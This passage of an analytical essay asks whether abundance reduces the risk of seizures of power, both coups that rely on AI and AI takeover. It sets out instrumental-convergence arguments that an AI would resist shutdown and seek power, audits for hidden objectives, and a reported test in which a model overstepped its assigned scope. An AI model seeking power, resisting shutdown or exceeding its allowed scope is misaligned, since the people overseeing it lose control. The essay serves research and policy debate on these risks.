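A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a different objection, that a plotter who relies on AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to keep it in check, because he is trying to do without them. His attempt would therefore make it much easier for AI systems to take power for themselves. This makes a coup that relies on AI less attractive to a sensible plotter, but more dangerous to everyone if a reckless one tries it.

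### Rules, audits and shared access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to train models to refuse to help anyone, including the chief executive, carry out a coup. They also recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties and sharing the strongest systems among several institutions. They say governments should buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that a single corrupted model can't control all of it.

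If copies of one model all behave alike, a model that reliably refuses unlawful orders would leave the plotter with no helpers. AI soldiers could then be safer than human ones, who sometimes obey such orders. But it is hard to decide who should write the rules. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei has since listed this clash among the costly choices his company made for safety. Such limits could restrain a president who wanted an obedient army, but they also give a company's unelected leaders a say over what an army can do.

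Audits have had some success. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three of them did. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's inner workings and training data, so an audit may be of little use unless the company cooperates fully.

Sharing access is also risky, because a system that could help a parliament defend itself could also help a group like Aum Shinrikyo. This is one reason companies hold back their strongest models. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders can't easily judge how large a lead such a model gives its owner, though this is no sign of a plot.

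The lead could grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but the redactions left the public little means of checking METR's conclusions.

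In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last problem is the most serious because an evaluator with no legal powers could raise an alarm about a hidden loyalty but could not stop an owner who ignored it.

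### When the gamble pays

These safeguards address the means and opportunity to seize power. Abundance would make them less important if it removed the motive.

Whether an attempt is worth making depends on how much the actor values what he has now, what he would have after a victory and what he would have after a failure. Writing U for that value, an attempt pays if the chance of success is above:

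p* = [U(now) − U(failure)] / [U(victory) − U(failure)]

Suppose someone controls 1% of the world's resources and may try for all of them. Failure would leave him with 0.01%.

If every unit of resources is worth the same to him (linear utility), his break-even chance is (1 − 0.01)/(100 − 0.01), or about 1%. If every tenfold increase is worth the same (logarithmic utility), he needs a chance above two in four, or 50%, because going from 0.01% to 1% takes two tenfold steps and going from 0.01% to 100% takes four.

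| How the actor values resources | Chance of success needed | If the world becomes 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally (linear) | About 1% | No change |
| Every tenfold increase counts equally (logarithmic) | 50% | No change |
| Every tenfold increase counts a tenth as much as the one before | 99% | No change |
| Has all he wants already | The attempt never pays | Still never pays |
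| Cares only about rank | Depends on how much better first place is | No change |

Growth makes no difference in the first three rows because it multiplies all three outcomes by the same factor. This counts against the claim that abundance ends conflict. Someone with logarithmic utility gains less from each extra dollar as he gets richer, but he is just as willing to gamble in a world 100 times richer. If Stevenson's finding that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income holds at such levels, many ordinary people are like this.

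Abundance matters for people whose wants have a limit. Suppose someone with the same 1% share wants only one unit of resources. In a world with 10 units, he holds a tenth of a unit, and trying to seize power is worthwhile if his chance of success is above about 10%. In a world with 100 units, he already has his one unit, and no attempt is worth the risk. But if the world grows to 10,000 units, even the 0.01% he would keep after failing is a full unit. He then has no material reason either to try or to hold back, so a small grudge or a wish for glory could be enough to make him try. A very rich society would have to deter him with punishments that wealth can't soften, such as prison.

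Fear of losing ground also makes an actor more willing to gamble. If the logarithmic actor expects to fall to 0.1% by doing nothing, failure would only reduce that tenfold, to 0.01%, so he should gamble whenever his chance of success is above 25%. A president who faces prosecution after leaving office is in this position, and so is a government that expects a rival to build stronger AI first.

### Rulers, believers and founders

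Marcus Crassus was among the richest men in Rome when he invaded the Parthian Empire, where he died in 53 BC. The ancient biographer Plutarch thought he envied the military victories of Pompey and Caesar. More money could not have satisfied that envy, because he wanted to rank above those two men.

Most people, unlike Crassus, wouldn't risk a comfortable life for an even chance of controlling the world, and many would turn down that control if it were offered to them. But the people who get close to supreme power are unrepresentative, because getting there usually takes ambition and a tolerance for risk. Their motives matter most because they are the ones in a position to attempt a takeover. If 200 people could attempt one and 95% of them already had all they wanted, ten would still have a reason to try.

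Ideologues may come closest to linear utility. Someone who thinks every unbeliever is damned has as much reason to want the last convert as the first. Controlling the whole world could therefore be worth 100 times as much to him as controlling 1% of it, and he might accept a 1% chance of success. Fanatics like Asahara, who expected catastrophe and believed he was destined to survive it, may not weigh the chances at all.

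It is harder to say what founders of AI companies want, but OpenAI's early years offer a little evidence. In September 2017, OpenAI founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to their co-founder Elon Musk about his proposed terms for a new company. They feared the terms could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence, a system able to do nearly everything people can. They acknowledged that he had told them he did not want such control, and recalled his own worry that Hassabis might use the technology to become a dictator. The emails became public through a lawsuit and cover one negotiation, so they don't establish anyone's motives. But making everyone rich would not have settled the dispute, because it was over control, and each side had reason to fear what someone else would do with it.

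### Why most goals make power useful

An AI system might also seek power without any human asking it to. It could do this without having feelings, just by pursuing some goal the way a chess program pursues a win, choosing actions that make the goal more likely.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means are useful for almost any goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that even a system built to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being shut down.

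Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. They define the power of a position as the average value a system could get from it, over a wide range of possible goals. Suppose a system can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose later among three others. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to serve that goal best, so staying on is the better choice in three cases out of four. With 99 outcomes to choose from later, it is the better choice in 99 cases out of 100. Turner and colleagues proved that a similar result holds in a wide class of environments for systems that pursue their goals perfectly.

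The philosopher Joe Carlsmith extended this into an argument about catastrophe. He argues that companies will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, but that it will be much harder to give these agents the right goals than to make them look good enough to use. He concludes that some will then seek power on a scale that ends with humanity permanently losing control.

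### How far the argument goes

Several philosophers accept that power is useful but deny that this makes a takeover likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe must therefore show that an AI system would not just find power useful but pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity, and that nothing else it valued would stop it.

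Defenders answer that training often produces goals nobody intended. Trainers wanted one system to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the red block's height, but it learned to tip the red block onto its end instead. Another learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, while a language model learns from text about nearly everything people care about. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

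This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan. It is weaker evidence of how a model would act during a long task, when nobody asks it about morality and breaking a rule would help it finish.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis, supposing that a system's desires were random. Gallow found that a rational system would still be biased towards some kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more options later. Gallow did not find such a bias towards everything on Bostrom's list, and thinks these biases only weakly support Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe.

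Other critics question particular steps in the argument. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require a system to preserve its goals, because a system that has dropped a goal isn't failing at anything it is trying to do. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Taking over a power station might raise a coffee-making robot's chance of making the coffee from 99.9% to 99.91%, but it isn't obvious that such a small gain gives the robot a reason to do it.

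Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the argument. He agrees that knowing which option gives a system more power often isn't enough to predict its choice. A system choosing between a reliable way of getting one of two outcomes and an unreliable way of getting one of ten will decide based on how particular it is about outcomes. But a system with a good chance of absolute power would have reason to pursue it under nearly any goal, because it could then bring about almost any outcome it liked. So the prediction that systems will seek power works best in the cases that would matter most. Tarsney assumes a system that always maximises the expected value of its goal, and he isn't sure how much weight the wider argument deserves.

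Tarsney's and Thorstad's arguments are mostly compatible. Power would be useful to many AI systems, but a system that cared enough about people would not seek it. The remaining dispute is whether developers can reliably train that restraint into a system, and check that they have, before the system could succeed at a takeover.

### What human plenty does and doesn't change

None of these arguments depends on how rich people are. In the example with four outcomes, the system does best by staying on in three of the four cases, whether its owners are poor or rich. Abundance can satisfy a recruit who would otherwise fight for pay, but not an AI system's own goal.

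People could still use their wealth to make a takeover less attractive to an AI system by offering it a bargain. If a system expects people to replace it or change its goals, doing nothing may be worth no more to it than trying and failing, so even a tiny chance of success could justify an attempt. Suppose people promised it 1% of all resources to use for its own harmless purposes. If its utility were linear in resources, it would then need about a 1% chance of success to justify a takeover, which is only a small improvement. If 1% gave it all it could use, no attempt would be worth the risk. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have made a related proposal to let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they gain more from peace than from conflict.

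A rich society could give away 1% much more easily than a poor one. Trust would be harder to establish, because the system would need good reason to think that people would still honour the promise years later. People would also need a way to distinguish a system that would be satisfied with 1% from one that only claimed it would be.

Abundance could make people less able to resist a seizure of power. The strike against Kapp worked because the power stations stopped when the workers went home. If machines ran the power stations, a strike would not stop them. Governments would also have less reason to listen to people whose work they no longer need, as Drago and Laine warn.

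Oversight could weaken for the same reason. Someone who has never run a power grid or written software will find it hard to judge whether an AI is doing the job properly, and a society that lives well off its machines will be reluctant to switch them off. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) thinks AI's unreliability currently protects people from a sudden takeover. He worries more that making AI reliable will mean rebuilding human work around it. People would then lose, job by job, the ability to do without AI, and each step could look sensible.

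Wealth also gives people a reason to be patient. While millions still die of treatable diseases, each year that useful AI is delayed means more deaths. Once most of those deaths are prevented, waiting another year to test a new system does much less harm. But the AI that produces the abundance may already be strong enough to be dangerous, so much of the caution has to come earlier, when delay still means many deaths. Companies can slow down before then. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that they had slowed some training to improve safety. Whether they keep doing so will depend on what their rivals do, and wealth doesn't remove that competitive pressure.

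### What tests of current systems have found

Current AI systems sometimes exceed their instructions. In a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off.

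The model had been told to get past a network's defences and went too far, so this was not an attempt to take power. The incident does bear on Thorstad's reply about the cancer experiment, since a model that can explain why a limit matters may still overstep it during a task. Interpretations of such incidents have also shifted. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz lists, complained that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that they came from a faulty set-up rather than misaligned goals, and that it had later retreated from the letter.

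In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic adds that it could be wrong if the models have stronger hidden abilities than it thinks, or if they recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" in February and has since raised that rating to "low", The Next Web reports.

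Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

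The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but the reviewers state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of the risk from AI agents they used internally.

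Cotra, who works with METR, thinks nobody has a settled way yet to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. If the reviewers are right about why the risk was low in July, their finding will become less reassuring as models become more capable, even if users are materially well off.
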